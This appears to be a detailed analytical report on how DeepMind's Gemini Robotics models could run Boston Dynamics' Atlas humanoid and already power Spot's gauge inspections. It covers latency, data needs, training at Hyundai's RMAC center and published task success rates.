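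The clearest figure for faster adaptation is for Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a smaller VLA that DeepMind released with version 2 and that runs entirely on the robot. According to Parada, it adapts to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Its 2025 predecessor needed a separate copy for every type of robot, while the new model can learn from several types at once and uses motion transfer. DeepMind showed it adapting to robots from Dexmate and Trossen and to the SO101, an inexpensive hobbyist arm. These robots differ considerably in shape, sensors and number of joints.

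This is a large improvement on building a new dataset for each robot. But the figure is the amount of data that two-armed robots needed to begin doing the demonstrated tasks. Atlas also has legs, and its hands move with its whole body. A few hours of data may be enough for Atlas to start handling parts at a table, but nobody has published a comparable figure for a humanoid that walks.

### What Atlas would need

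DeepMind thanked Boston Dynamics among its partners when it released version 2, but all the robots it named in the demonstrations came from other companies. Any account of what the move to Atlas would involve is therefore an inference from what Boston Dynamics has published about the robot and what DeepMind has done elsewhere.

| Requirement | Documented for Atlas | Inferred from other robots |
|---|---|---|
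| Joints and their limits | 56 degrees of freedom; joints that can turn all the way round | The model can learn a new set of joints from examples of that robot |
| Hands | A newer hand with 13 degrees of freedom, and touch sensors | Skills from 22-degree-of-freedom hands and two-fingered grippers may partly carry over |
| Cameras | A view in all directions | The model can adapt to cameras in new positions |
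| Link to the whole-body controller | Worked on the electric prototype with Toyota's LBM | A Gemini model can direct the legs of a humanoid, as it did on Apollo 2 |

Adapting the model to Atlas's joints is partly routine work. The decoder has to output a list of commands that fits Atlas, and software has to block any command that would exceed a joint's range or drive an arm into the body. Getting the model to use movements that people cannot demonstrate, such as Atlas's half-turn of the torso, is harder. A model that has learned mainly from human operators and more human-like robots will probably take several steps to turn around instead. To get the faster movement, Boston Dynamics would have to add examples of it, perhaps from animation and simulation, as it did for the refrigerator lift.

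The model must also adapt grasps to hands of different designs. A hand with 13 degrees of freedom has fewer joints to control than one with 22, but it can't reproduce some of the other hand's grasps. If a demonstration uses two fingers to hold a cable and a third to push the plug, Atlas may need a different method. This limitation matters less for many factory parts, which need only a firm hold from two sides, as a two-fingered gripper provides.

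Objects look different depending on where a robot's cameras are. A bin at the bottom of the image from one robot's head camera may be near the middle of the image from Atlas, which stands 1.9 meters tall. A camera near the hand shows the fingers closing on a part that the hand often hides from a head camera. DeepMind's success with robots that have different sensors suggests that a few hundred examples can correct for much of this, but the examples have to come from Atlas with its final set of cameras. If Boston Dynamics moves a camera later, it may need to record some of them again.

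The link to the whole-body controller is the biggest decision. One option is for the VLA to command all the joints directly. The other is to keep the interface from Toyota's LBM, which left the joints to the controller. This does not save many numbers. Two hands, two feet and a torso take six numbers each to describe, or 30 in all, and two hands with 13 degrees of freedom add 26:

5 × 6 + 2 × 13 = 56

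This total happens to equal Atlas's 56 degrees of freedom, even though it excludes the numbers for the neck. The advantage is still that the VLA does not have to learn to balance.

*Gemini Robotics* supports a division of this kind. It says that, depending on the robot and its surroundings, VLAs have to work with lower-level controllers that avoid obstacles, keep the robot stable and limit contact forces. Version 2.5 can balance a robot, which complicates the choice because DeepMind has not explained how the model shares that work with other software on Apollo 2. If both systems tried to balance Atlas, they could interfere with each other. The VLA might lean the torso forward to reach into a bin while the controller pulled it back. Boston Dynamics and DeepMind would have to decide which system chooses the footsteps and which has final control when a reach threatens to tip the robot over.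 Final control almost certainly belongs with the faster controller because of the delay.

### Running the model remotely or on the robot

A factory could run the vision-language-action (VLA) model in a data center, as DeepMind did in March 2025, or on each Atlas. Boston Dynamics and DeepMind have not announced which they will choose. DeepMind gave no latency or control rate when it announced version 2, so the 250-millisecond latency from 2025 is still the best published guide to remote operation.

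The amount of data should not be an obstacle. Suppose Atlas sends three color images of 640 by 480 pixels, four times a second. At three bytes per pixel, this comes to

640 × 480 × 3 × 3 × 4 ≈ 11 million bytes per second

or about 88 megabits per second. Ordinary compression can reduce this by a factor of ten or more, to a rate that a good wireless network can handle for dozens of robots.

Interruptions are a greater concern. In the earlier balance example, an uncorrected drift of two centimeters would grow to 23 centimeters in one second, and the robot would be falling by then. A network can easily drop out for that long in a building full of metal and moving machinery, so balance control has to run on the robot, wherever the VLA runs. With a local whole-body controller, an interruption would leave Atlas standing at the rack with a part in its hands, waiting for its next chunk of actions.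 That is safe enough for a moment, but several interruptions an hour would delay the line.

Running the VLA on the robot removes this dependence and the delay of sending images over the network. It also lets Hyundai keep images of its production inside the plant unless it chooses to share them for training. But every Atlas then has to carry a processor powerful enough to run the model, and that processor draws on the same battery as the motors. The model also has to be smaller. On all three robots, the 2025 on-device model did worse than version 1.5 on unfamiliar scenes, objects and instructions. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes the comparison as unequal because the on-device model was older and had trained on less data, so its size explains only part of the difference.

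Running the model remotely lets one group of processors serve many robots, since they do not all need a new chunk at the same instant. It also lets DeepMind improve the model without touching the robots, though factories may see this as a risk. A new version that is better on average may be worse at placing one particular bracket, so Hyundai would want to test every task before the change reached a production line. Hyundai could ask DeepMind to keep the old version available, or it could install new versions itself on robots that run the model locally.

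One compromise is to keep the ER model in a data center and run the VLA on the robot, because a plan for the next few minutes can arrive a second late without harm. Another is for Hyundai to run the larger VLA on servers inside the plant. This would shorten the network path and keep the images on site, but DeepMind would have to let its model run on a customer's hardware, and neither company has said whether the agreement allows that.

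A local VLA with a remote ER model looks like the best fit for a car plant, but DeepMind has yet to show a local VLA controlling a humanoid's whole body. It used the full version of Gemini Robotics 2 to make a humanoid walk, bend and place objects. It demonstrated On-Device 2 on two-armed robots with no legs to control.

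## The reasoning model and its first use on the Spot robot

The ER model plans the work that the VLA carries out. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives the example of packing a suitcase for London. With the user's permission, the ER model looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, chooses suitable clothes and sends the VLA an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA then divides that instruction into movements of a few seconds each.

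DeepMind released ER 1.5 in September 2025, ER 1.6 in April 2026 and ER 2 in July 2026. The November release that Parada announced was a new VLA, so ER 2 was still the current reasoning model in early December. Any developer can use the ER models over the internet, while DeepMind has limited its newer VLAs to selected partners. This difference in access helps explain why the partnership's first product used an ER model.

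### Finding objects and checking results

The model locates an object by marking a point on the camera image. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) describes a format in which both coordinates run from 0 to 1,000, whatever the size of the image. Other software combines the point with readings from the robot's 3D sensors to calculate where the object is. At a distance of 1.5 meters, a camera with a 60-degree field of view covers a width of about 1.7 meters, so one step on the scale is about 1.7 millimeters. That is precise enough to grasp a door handle if the model marks the right spot.

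A model can also mark things that are not there. Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, compared the models on a picture of tools and asked for a wheelbarrow, which was not in it. ER 1.5 marked one and missed a pair of scissors. ER 1.6 left out the wheelbarrow and correctly counted two hammers and six pliers. This is only one picture, but the same mistake at a parts bin would make a robot reach for a part that had run out.

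Checking each step pays off most in long jobs. In the earlier example of 30 steps that each succeed 90% of the time, the whole job succeeded only about 4% of the time. If the ER model notices every failure and retries once, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the job 74%. If it notices only 80% of failures, the result is

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.972 for each step

0.972³⁰ ≈ 43% for the job

The opposite error also has a cost, since repeating a step that worked could knock a part back out of its slot.

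A single camera often cannot show whether a step succeeded, because the robot's hand hides the object. ER 1.6 was better than its predecessors at combining several views, such as one from above and one from the wrist. Rocket Drew wrote in The Information that ER 1.6 improved only incrementally at detecting when a task was finished if it had a single camera.

### The planning loop

To connect a robot to the model, a developer first describes each of the robot's abilities as a tool, which is a function with a name and a short explanation. The model picks a tool, the developer's program runs it on the robot, and the result goes back to the model, as Google's *Robotics with streaming* explains. With a limit on retries added, the loop looks like this:

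```
history = []
failures = 0
while not finished(goal, history):
    step = next_step(goal, latest_image(), history)
    result = call_tool(step)
    history.append((step, result))
    if succeeded(step, result, latest_image()):
        failures = 0
    else:
        failures = failures + 1
        if failures == 3:
            ask_for_help()
            break
```

The ER model supplies the answers for `finished`, `next_step` and `succeeded`. Everything else is ordinary code. Suppose a plant manager asks Spot to check a pressure gauge and report any reading above 6 bar. A run might go as follows:

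| Round | Step the model chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walk to the gauge | Spot arrives |
| 2 | Take a picture | Glare hides the needle, so the step fails |
| 3 | Take a picture from further left | The needle is visible |
| 4 | Read the gauge | 7.2 bar |
| 5 | Report the reading as abnormal | The manager receives the picture and the value |

In a conventional program, an engineer would have had to foresee the glare and write a rule for it. But the model can be wrong in any round of the loop. It might accept the picture with the glare and invent a reading. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER* warns developers that the models occasionally give false information, especially when a request is ambiguous or a scene is unlike their training data.

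### Spot at home and in customers' plants

Engineers at Boston Dynamics tried such a loop on Spot during a hackathon in 2025. The company's *Tools for Your To-Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes how ER 1.5 followed instructions on a whiteboard and had the robot tidy shoes and soda cans in a house. The engineers gave the model tools for only five kinds of action: moving between locations, taking pictures, identifying objects, grasping them and putting them down. Spot's existing software handled the walking and grasping. The model acted much like an operator who drives Spot with a tablet and taps the object it should pick up.

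The engineers spent most of their effort describing the tools. "Take a picture" was too vague, so they explained that the gripper camera was the most informative and that the front cameras were too low to show a tabletop. The tools also reported problems in words, such as that Spot could not pick something up while its hand was full. The model then adjusted its next step. It could make Spot do only what was on the list of tools, which kept the robot predictable, but Boston Dynamics called the work experimental and did not publish a success rate.

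The first product for customers was narrower. On April 14, 2026, Boston Dynamics announced that it had added Gemini and ER 1.6 to AIVI-Learning, the part of its Orbit software that analyzes Spot's inspection pictures. According to Robotics and Automation News' *Boston Dynamics integrates Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics model into Spot inspection platform* (2026), the company wanted its robots to go beyond detecting objects and reason about their surroundings. The model interprets the pictures Spot brings back, which covers the fourth round of the example above and perhaps the fifth, but Boston Dynamics did not describe it as choosing Spot's route.

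Customers already enrolled in AIVI-Learning received the new model on April 8. Boston Dynamics' *AIVI-Learning Now Powered by Google Gemini Robotics* lists gauge reading as a new type of inspection, alongside counting pallets, finding puddles and measuring the liquid level in a sight glass (a window in a tank or pipe). Customers can also read the model's reasoning, which helps them tell whether a pump is broken or the model misread the picture. Orbit can connect to a plant's maintenance software, so an abnormal reading can lead to a repair order.

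Some evidence suggests that customers benefit from Spot's inspections, but it is hard to say how much of the benefit comes from Gemini. An article that Boston Dynamics includes in its media coverage attributes customers' gains to 2025 software updates that used Gemini Robotics-ER. It reports that the brewer AB InBev could monitor a brewery five times as much as a year earlier, and that Spot's inspections at the tire maker Michelin led to 72 work orders. But Boston Dynamics' announcement dates the switch to Gemini to April 2026. Robotics 24/7's *Boston Dynamics releases Spot and Orbit 5.1 update* reports that AIVI-Learning was already part of the earlier Orbit 5.1 release, with models that Boston Dynamics hosted. Some or all of the gains may therefore have come from the older models, or from sending a robot round more often.

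AIVI-Learning customers must share their data so that Boston Dynamics can improve the models, but the company promises not to pass the data on to anyone else. This seems to conflict with TechSpot's report that data from Boston Dynamics' robots would improve Gemini, unless the report referred to other data, such as recordings from Atlas. Boston Dynamics updates the models in the cloud, so customers don't have to do any work to get the updates. Google shut down ER 1.6 for outside developers after August 31, so Boston Dynamics has probably moved its customers to ER 2.

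### How the model reads a gauge

To read a pressure gauge, the model has to find the needle, the tick marks and the numbers, work out how they relate, and read the unit. Some meters have several needles, one for each digit, so needles at 3, 7 and 2 mean 372.

ER 1.6 does this with what Google calls agentic vision, in which the model writes and runs short programs while it examines a picture. It first crops and enlarges the gauge. It then marks points on it, such as the tip of the needle and the ends of the scale, and calculates the reading from their positions. For a round gauge with evenly spaced marks, the usual calculation is

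reading = minimum + (needle angle / angle of the full scale) × (maximum − minimum)

where both angles start at the lowest mark. If a scale from 0 to 10 bar covers 270 degrees and the needle is at 194 degrees, the reading is 194/270 × 10 ≈ 7.2 bar.

Zooming helps partly because of the coordinate scale. If the gauge fills a twentieth of the picture's width, it is only 50 steps across and the needle is at most 25 steps long. Marking the tip one step too far to the side then changes the angle by 2.3 degrees, or almost 0.1 bar. Once the gauge fills the picture, the needle can be up to 500 steps long, and the same error changes the angle by about 0.1 degrees. Zooming cannot restore detail the camera didn't record, so Spot still has to take a sharp picture from a suitable position.

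Graesser and Xu tested four configurations on instrument reading:

| Model | Correct readings |
|---|---|
| ER 1.5 | 23% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general model | 67% |
| ER 1.6 without agentic vision | 86% |
| ER 1.6 with agentic vision | 93% |

The extra step halved the errors, from 14 in every 100 readings to 7, but it accounted for less than half of the improvement over ER 1.5. A general model with no special training for robots scored 67%, which suggests that progress in Gemini contributed a lot. Graesser and Xu did not report how many pictures they used or how close a reading had to be to count as correct.

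At 93% accuracy, a plant that checks 200 gauges a day would get about 14 wrong readings. If two of the gauges were abnormal, the staff could spend more time on false alarms than on real faults. Many wrong readings would do no harm, since a reading of 4.1 bar instead of 4.3 would not trigger an alarm, so a customer also needs to know how large the errors are. Google advises developers to repeat the question and average the answers when precision matters. This reduces random errors, but glare on the glass would cause errors each time, so a second picture from another angle would be more useful.

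Google's *Agentic vision* includes a prompt for ER 2 to read a gauge and then calculate how long the value will take to reach its maximum at the current rate. This could warn a maintenance team before the gauge reaches its limit. A single picture cannot show a rate of change, so the model would need earlier readings, which Orbit can supply because it keeps a visual history of each site.

### Following a task on video

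One picture is usually enough to read a gauge because it changes slowly, but a robot's own work changes from moment to moment. DeepMind built ER 2 on the general model Gemini 3.5 Flash and improved its ability to follow a task on video. Hansen and Xu (2026) reported two measures of this ability in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*.

Moment finding tests whether the model can identify when something happens in a video, such as when a cup is full or a knot is tied. ER 2 achieved 91.3% accuracy, with a mean absolute distance of 0.96 seconds. This distance is the average gap between the model's answer and the true time, whether the answer was early or late. Most answers may be much closer than the average and a few much worse. For example, errors of 0.2, 0.4 and 2.4 seconds would average one second. Hansen and Xu did not define how close an answer had to be to count as accurate.

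The 0.96 seconds is an error in timing, not the time the model takes to respond. An error of about a second hardly matters for a part that stays on a rack, but a robot pouring 100 milliliters a second would spill or underfill by almost half a cup.

In progress classification, the model estimates how complete a task is by choosing one of five brackets, each spanning 20 percentage points. ER 2 chose the right bracket 57.4% of the time, against 20% for random guessing if the brackets are equally common. Some of its mistakes may be small, such as placing a task that is 39% complete in the 40–60% bracket. The measure is useful for noticing that a robot has stopped making progress, but less useful for deciding whether a job is done, because a plug that is nearly in belongs in the same top bracket as one that is fully in.

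In live use, Google's streaming service accepts at most one picture a second, and the model does not respond to a new picture unless asked. The developer's program therefore sends a picture every second with a request to check the current step. These checks continue while the robot moves, so it does not have to stop and wait after every action. However, the model may not see a dropped part until it has reached the floor, because the part can fall between two pictures.

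Hansen and Xu also tested how well the model directs other software, pairing it with a real VLA, a simulated one and a person who controlled the robot remotely. The test with a person largely separates planning from movement. If a skilled operator carries out every instruction and the job still fails, the plan was probably at fault. ER 2 did better than ER 1.6 in all three settings. Parada wrote that ER 2 could manage tasks that take several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

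In one demonstration, a person asked for a snack, and ER 2 used Spot's navigation and arm functions to have the robot fetch popcorn. The setup resembled the hackathon's, but the newer model could follow the task as it happened. DeepMind published the code, so other Spot owners can repeat the demonstration. ER 2 also reads more kinds of instrument than ER 1.6. Hansen and Xu tested it on ten types, including rulers and liquid thermometers, and reported that it was more accurate than the other models in their comparison.

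### Several robots on one job

ER 2 can also divide a job between robots, which DeepMind demonstrated with Apollo 2 and a pair of Franka arms. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the robots can account for each other's physical strengths and delegate tasks. In Google's sample code, sending a message is another tool the model can call. The model chooses a recipient, either the user or another robot, and writes a sentence. The program also speaks the sentence aloud, so people nearby can hear what the robots have arranged.

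Messages in ordinary language suit unusual situations, such as one robot asking another to hold a bag open, but they are a poor way to run a fleet on a production line, where software already schedules thousands of parts and a misunderstood sentence could delay production. Boston Dynamics says it plans to add Atlas to Orbit, the software that already manages Spot and Stretch. Central software like Orbit is more likely to assign routine jobs, with the ER model handling exceptions.

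### From Spot to Atlas

The ER model's work on Spot is useful preparation for Atlas tasks that depend on images and language. A model that can read a gauge can probably read a part number on a bin, and one that can detect a puddle may also detect an empty rack. Boston Dynamics can reuse the planning loop too. It would replace Spot's tools with tools for Atlas, including the VLA, and write new descriptions of Atlas's cameras and hands. The company can also apply what it has learned from running a Gemini model for paying customers.

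Spot's inspections provide much less evidence about handling parts. To check a gauge, the robot needs to walk to it and see it clearly, and it can take another picture if the first is blurred. Factory work involves contact, and an arm that pushes a trim panel at the wrong angle may scratch it, which a second attempt will not fix. Spot did pick things up in the tidying demonstration, but its own software controlled the grasp, and a shoe is hard to damage.

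Force is especially hard for ER 2 to judge because the model accepts text, pictures, video and sound but no direct touch signal. A clip that has snapped into place can look the same as one that is a millimeter short. The model might detect the click from sound in a quiet room, but less reliably in a car plant. It would be better for Atlas's hand or a power tool to measure the force and send the model the result as text, much as Spot's tools reported that its hand was full.

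The pace of the work also differs. An extra ten seconds rarely matters in an inspection. If Atlas has 60 seconds for each part and pauses for two seconds after each of five steps to check its work, checking takes a sixth of its time. ER 2 can avoid some of these pauses by checking while the robot moves, but Hansen and Xu did not report how much time this saves over a whole job.

A factory would also need to check Google's standard terms before using ER 2 on Atlas. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits use in safety-critical work, where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. A plant can use Spot's readings to plan maintenance under that rule, but not as a substitute for an automatic shutoff valve. It is less clear whether the rule allows a 90-kilogram humanoid to carry parts near workers. Google also requires developers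 to obtain consent from identifiable people around a robot if its cameras or microphones record them. Atlas would have far more people in view in a car plant than Spot does at most of the gauges it inspects. Boston Dynamics may have negotiated different terms.

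## How Atlas is taught factory work

Boston Dynamics was able to use Gemini on Spot by describing the robot's existing skills to the model, but Atlas first has to learn most of its factory skills. Trainers teach it at RMAC, inside Hyundai's plant near Savannah, on copies of the places where it will work. The companies have not published a complete record of any one task, but they have described enough of the stages to follow one example, in which Atlas takes door handles out of bins and puts them on a rack in the order the assembly line needs.

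### A copy of the workstation

The trainers first need to know exactly what the factory wants. An instruction such as "Put the handles on the rack" doesn't specify how many versions of the handle there are, how soon each handle must follow the last, or what to do with a scratched one. Boston Dynamics plans to prepare this way for its 2027 trial at GlobalFoundries. According to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026), the companies want to identify suitable tasks, check the customer's requirements and begin training on specific jobs.

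The next step is to copy the workstation. The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) describes a film that shows car bodies, parts shelves and workbenches at RMAC arranged much as they are in a plant. Boston Dynamics made the film with Hyundai and Bloomberg's media studio and released it on September 30. At the copied station, Atlas can drop a handle without stopping production, and trainers can stage a rare mishap fifty times in an afternoon. The copy also has to include the real station's nuisances, such as half-empty bins, glare and handles caught in their packaging, so that Atlas doesn't encounter them for the first time on the line.

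### Recording the demonstrations

Trainers then do the task by controlling the robot remotely. Boston Dynamics announced in September that trainers were teleoperating Atlas at RMAC, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026). The Decoder reported that the company also uses motion-capture suits, which record how a person's body moves.

A teleoperated recording contains the robot's camera images, its joint positions and the commands it received. A motion-capture suit worn without a robot records only the person's movement, which software has to convert to Atlas's proportions. The recording doesn't include Atlas's camera view or the force of the person's grip, so it is more useful for showing how to bend down to a low bin than how to pick up a handle. If the suit controls the robot live, that is also teleoperation.

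Boston Dynamics has not published the number of demonstrations that Atlas needs for a factory task. The results from DeepMind's and Toyota's two-armed robots suggest that fewer than 200 may be enough for some tasks. If the handle task needs 200 demonstrations of 40 seconds each, with another 40 seconds to reset the bins, recording takes

200 × 80 = 16,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours

so one trainer could finish it within a shift.

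### Simulation and training

Another job in the film calls for more simulation. Atlas bends down in front of a car, grips a wheel and tire with both arms and lifts them. Engineers can simulate this kind of lift fairly well, and a simulated fall doesn't damage anything. Small parts such as door handles are harder to simulate, so real demonstrations matter more for them.

Boston Dynamics' *Atlas evolution from research robot to industrial humanoid* describes combining reinforcement learning in simulation with learning from teleoperated demonstrations. In February 2025, the company and the Robotics and AI Institute began setting up a shared pipeline for reinforcement learning. They aimed to develop movement and handling skills that carry over to many situations, which would give trainers a better starting point for each new job.

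After people review and label the recordings, engineers train the model on them and test it. In the handle task, the labels have to distinguish the versions of the handle.

### Can Atlas learn a task in a day?

Hyundai Motor Group said in January that people can teach Atlas most tasks "in under a day". Rodriguez and colleagues at Boston Dynamics described a day as a goal, and teaching Atlas to lift a refrigerator took them longer. Hyundai's claim is plausible for a simple job if the model has already learned to handle similar objects and "teach" means only that Atlas can do the task at all.

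The task needs more testing before it is ready for production. Engineers who want reasonable confidence that the failure rate is below 1% need about 300 successful attempts in a row, because Atlas would have about a 5% chance of achieving that if its true failure rate were 1%. At 80 seconds each, 300 attempts take 6.7 hours, which is longer than the recording took. Several robots could share the testing, but after any failure the team would have to correct the model and start again.

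### Correction and release

Atlas may choose the wrong handle, miss the grasp or drop the part, and each error needs a different correction. Wrong choices require better labels or a better plan from the reasoning model, while missed grasps may require more demonstrations. Demonstrations of recovery are especially useful because skilled trainers seldom make the robot's mistakes. Their recordings may never show the hand two centimeters to the left of a handle, so if the robot's hand drifts there, the policy has no example of how to recover and the hand may drift further.

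Trainers can collect such examples by letting Atlas work until it goes wrong and then taking control, so that the recording starts in the situation the policy could not handle. The robot has suitable controls for this, since Boston Dynamics (2026) lists an autonomous mode, teleoperation and steering by tablet. Hyundai wants to use recoveries, along with movements such as lifts and turns, for training at RMAC, but has not described how trainers record them.

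Boston Dynamics says that once one Atlas has learned a task, the whole fleet can do it immediately. Sending a new model to other robots is indeed quick, but the robots are not perfectly identical. If a knock turns one camera by a single degree, an object 1.5 meters away appears about

1.5 m × tan(1°) ≈ 2.6 cm

from its true place. A model can learn to tolerate small differences, and regular calibration can correct larger ones, but each robot still needs a check before it starts work. An error in the model also spreads to the whole fleet.

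If all tasks share one model, adding a task also requires retesting the old ones. Testing 50 older tasks 100 times each, at 80 seconds per attempt, would take 111 robot-hours. Twenty robots could finish that in under six hours, though people would also have to reset the parts. This is one reason a training center needs many robots and a lot of space even if each new task requires little data.

### The training center in Georgia

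Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* that RMAC began pilot operations in June 2026 and full operations on September 22. The first tasks are preparing materials for logistics and sorting parts into assembly order. Le Fil Robotique's *Boston Dynamics vise un déploiement de 25 000 Atlas* (2026), an AI-written summary of an Interesting Engineering article, also lists stowing large parts. In mid-November, The Korea Daily still described the work at RMAC as learning and verification.

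Le Fil Robotique concluded from the teleoperation that the robots at work were not yet autonomous. That is true of the training, but teleoperation is weak evidence about what Atlas can do alone, because trainers have to control the robot to record demonstrations. The electric prototype had sorted roof racks without an operator at the same plant in the fall of 2025, before RMAC opened. A count of how often trained robots at RMAC finish a task without help would be stronger evidence, but Boston Dynamics has not released one.

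The number of robots at RMAC is not public. The film shows at least two Atlas robots moving around the same car while researchers stand next to them, watching the robots and the screens.

Sources disagree about when the center will expand about tenfold. According to WardsAuto, Jose Muñoz told investors in August that Hyundai would expand it more than tenfold by the end of 2026. In September, Boston Dynamics said it would move RMAC to a new building on the same campus in 2027, and Lee reported that Hyundai planned to build it that year. The 2027 date is more credible because it is more recent and both companies gave it. Muñoz may have meant that construction would begin in 2026.

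### Which models run at RMAC

Accounts of the opening do not name the model that runs on RMAC's robots. The best clue is a May investor presentation in which Hyundai Motor Group (2026) and Boston Dynamics described two AI "brains" for Atlas, a reasoning layer from DeepMind and a physical layer from Boston Dynamics. Taken literally, this means Gemini would plan the work and a Boston Dynamics model would move the hands. That would be a smaller role for DeepMind than Rodriguez suggested in January, when he hoped the partnership would produce new kinds of VLA. But "physical layer" may mean only the whole-body controller, in which case a Gemini VLA could still direct the hands.

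While a trainer is teleoperating Atlas, the robot needs only the whole-body controller, not a VLA. The recordings also don't tie Boston Dynamics to one model, because engineers could use the same images, joint positions and commands to train Gemini Robotics or a policy of their own, and then compare the two on the door handles.

### What Hyundai's factory data can teach

Hyundai's claim to have more real-world data than anyone else depends on what counts as data. Kia's *Hyundai Motor Group Marks CES 2026 with Major AI Robotics Announcements* (2026) counts sales data as well as data from manufacturing and logistics. Sales data may help a plant predict which parts it will need, but not teach Atlas how to handle them.

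A movement policy learns from observations paired with actions. Most factory data has only part of the observation and no robot actions:

| Data | What it can teach | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Production records | Which part each car needs, the order of work, common delays and defects | Images of the work, joint movements, contact forces |
| Video of workers | The order of steps, approximate hand paths, typical mishaps | Forces, anything the hands hide, movements of Atlas's own joints |
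| Digital designs of parts | Shapes and sizes for simulation | Reliable values for friction, wear and bending |
| Recordings from Atlas | Images paired with joint positions and commands, plus touch readings if the engineers save them | Situations the robot has not yet met |

Video is more useful than the table may suggest, because a model trained on robot recordings can estimate what movement connects one image to the next. It can then add approximate actions to videos of people. But it cannot recover a force that leaves no visible trace. Suppose two fingers hold a half-kilogram handle from opposite sides, and the coefficient of friction is 0.5. Each finger has to press with at least

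(0.5 × 9.8) / (2 × 0.5) = 4.9 newtons

to stop the handle from slipping. A grip of 4 newtons and one of 6 look almost the same on video until the handle falls.

Some production records include data related to force, such as the torque that powered screwdrivers in car plants commonly record for each screw. Atlas can learn from this how tight a screw should be, but not how to line up the tool or how hard to push on it.

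Production records also help engineers judge Atlas's work. If a worker on the line rejects a handle because it belongs to another car, the plant can trace the mistake to a particular robot and minute. Engineers can then label the recording from that minute as a failure without watching hours of video. Hyundai can do this for far more tasks than a robotics laboratory can, and its plants can supply the parts, workstations and experienced workers needed to demonstrate each job.

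The May presentation included a promise of "Millions of Hours of Data Accumulation" at RMAC, which had not yet opened. To record two million hours by teleoperation, 1,000 trainers would each have to work 2,000 hours. The figure is therefore more likely to include simulation or many years of autonomous work. Simulated hours are easy to accumulate, since the refrigerator lift alone took millions, but they do not show whether a skill works with real parts, which RMAC is meant to test.

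Working robots could eventually produce real recordings on that scale. If Hyundai deploys the 25,000 robots it plans and each works 4,000 hours a year, they will produce 100 million hours annually. Many of those hours would show the same few movements, so engineers would mainly want the failures and unusual cases. Hyundai has exceptional access to places for Atlas to collect data, but there is no public evidence that it has an unmatched store of the recordings a movement model needs. Walden, which has had robots in production at a Toyota plant since February, may have more recordings from regular factory work.

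### DeepMind's robots and the flow of data

Boston Dynamics' January announcement did not explain how the Atlas fleets planned for DeepMind and RMAC would divide the work. RMAC has to prepare particular jobs for a particular plant, while DeepMind needs more variety for a general model. DeepMind's fleet would therefore be most useful for trying many objects and instructions and for testing whether skills from Apollo transfer to Atlas.

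DeepMind can also collect Atlas data on its own robots, without asking Hyundai for recordings from a car plant. Recordings from the two fleets would be easy to combine only if the robots had the same hands and cameras, which is difficult while Boston Dynamics is still changing the hand. Recordings of household objects would also lack the clips, seals and trim panels that make car assembly hard.

Hyundai Motor Group's *CES 2026* (2026) describes a plan to send data from Atlas's factory work back to RMAC for retraining. The company calls such a system a "data flywheel", because better robots can do more work and so collect more data. Until Atlas starts regular production work, most of the new recordings will have to come from trainers and tests.

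Hyundai does not mention any data going to DeepMind in its description of the loop. TechSpot expected robot data to improve Gemini, but the companies have not said whether that data includes recordings from RMAC. They could keep those recordings at the plant and still use Gemini there by training a separate copy of the model on Hyundai's servers. DeepMind would then learn little from Hyundai's factories unless it received the retrained copy or detailed reports of its failures.

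## How reliably the models do factory tasks

Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 sorted metal brackets for Mercedes-Benz with a 96% success rate in 2026, the best published result for a Gemini model in a car factory. Boston Dynamics' account of its own factory trial with Atlas does not include a success rate, and the partners' announcements contain no result for Atlas running a Gemini vision-language-action model.

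To interpret a success rate, readers need to know how many attempts it covers, what counted as a failure and whether people stepped in to help. DeepMind's 2026 announcements leave out much of this information.

### Atlas at Hyundai's plant in fall 2025

Boston Dynamics made parts sequencing the first application for Atlas in 2025 because the work varies a lot and customers could expect a real return from automating it. That fall, the company took the electric prototype to HMGMA, Hyundai's plant in Georgia, and invited *60 Minutes* to what it called Atlas's "first deployment". The robot sorted roof racks for the assembly line without an operator.

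The trial is evidence that the prototype could do the job in a real plant, but it doesn't show how reliably, because the company did not report how many racks Atlas sorted, how many it dropped or misplaced, or how often an engineer had to help. The word "deployment" also overstates a test that took place more than two years before Hyundai plans to use Atlas in regular production.

The trial also did not test the partnership with DeepMind, which began some months later. Boston Dynamics gave no success rates for its later results with the product version, such as the refrigerator lift, and those results were not from production work.

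### Eleven tasks for Gemini Robotics 2

DeepMind has been more open about its models. When it released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, Google DeepMind published success rates for 11 tasks, all with the same trained model:

| Robot and hands | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
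| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| | Seal a plastic bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo arms, two-fingered grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Kitting with varied tools | 78.9% |
| | General picking and placing | 74.2% |

Kitting means gathering the items for a job, not assembling them, so it is the task closest to parts sequencing. But the 78.9% result comes from a pair of arms that did not have to balance. The humanoid failed more than half the time when picking something up from the floor, which matters for Atlas because some factory bins are low.

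The table doesn't give trial counts, but all five rates for the SharpaWave hands are multiples of 4%, as they would be after 25 attempts at each task. If DeepMind made 25 attempts per task, the 92% means 23 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 98%. The four lowest rates would mean 8 to 11 successes each, which are too close together to rank those tasks.

The difference in success rate between unscrewing a bulb and screwing one in is too large to be chance, even with only 25 attempts. To screw a bulb in, the robot has to line up the thread and keep it lined up while it turns. Similarly, in factory work, lifting a part out of a bin allows more error than pushing it into a tight slot.

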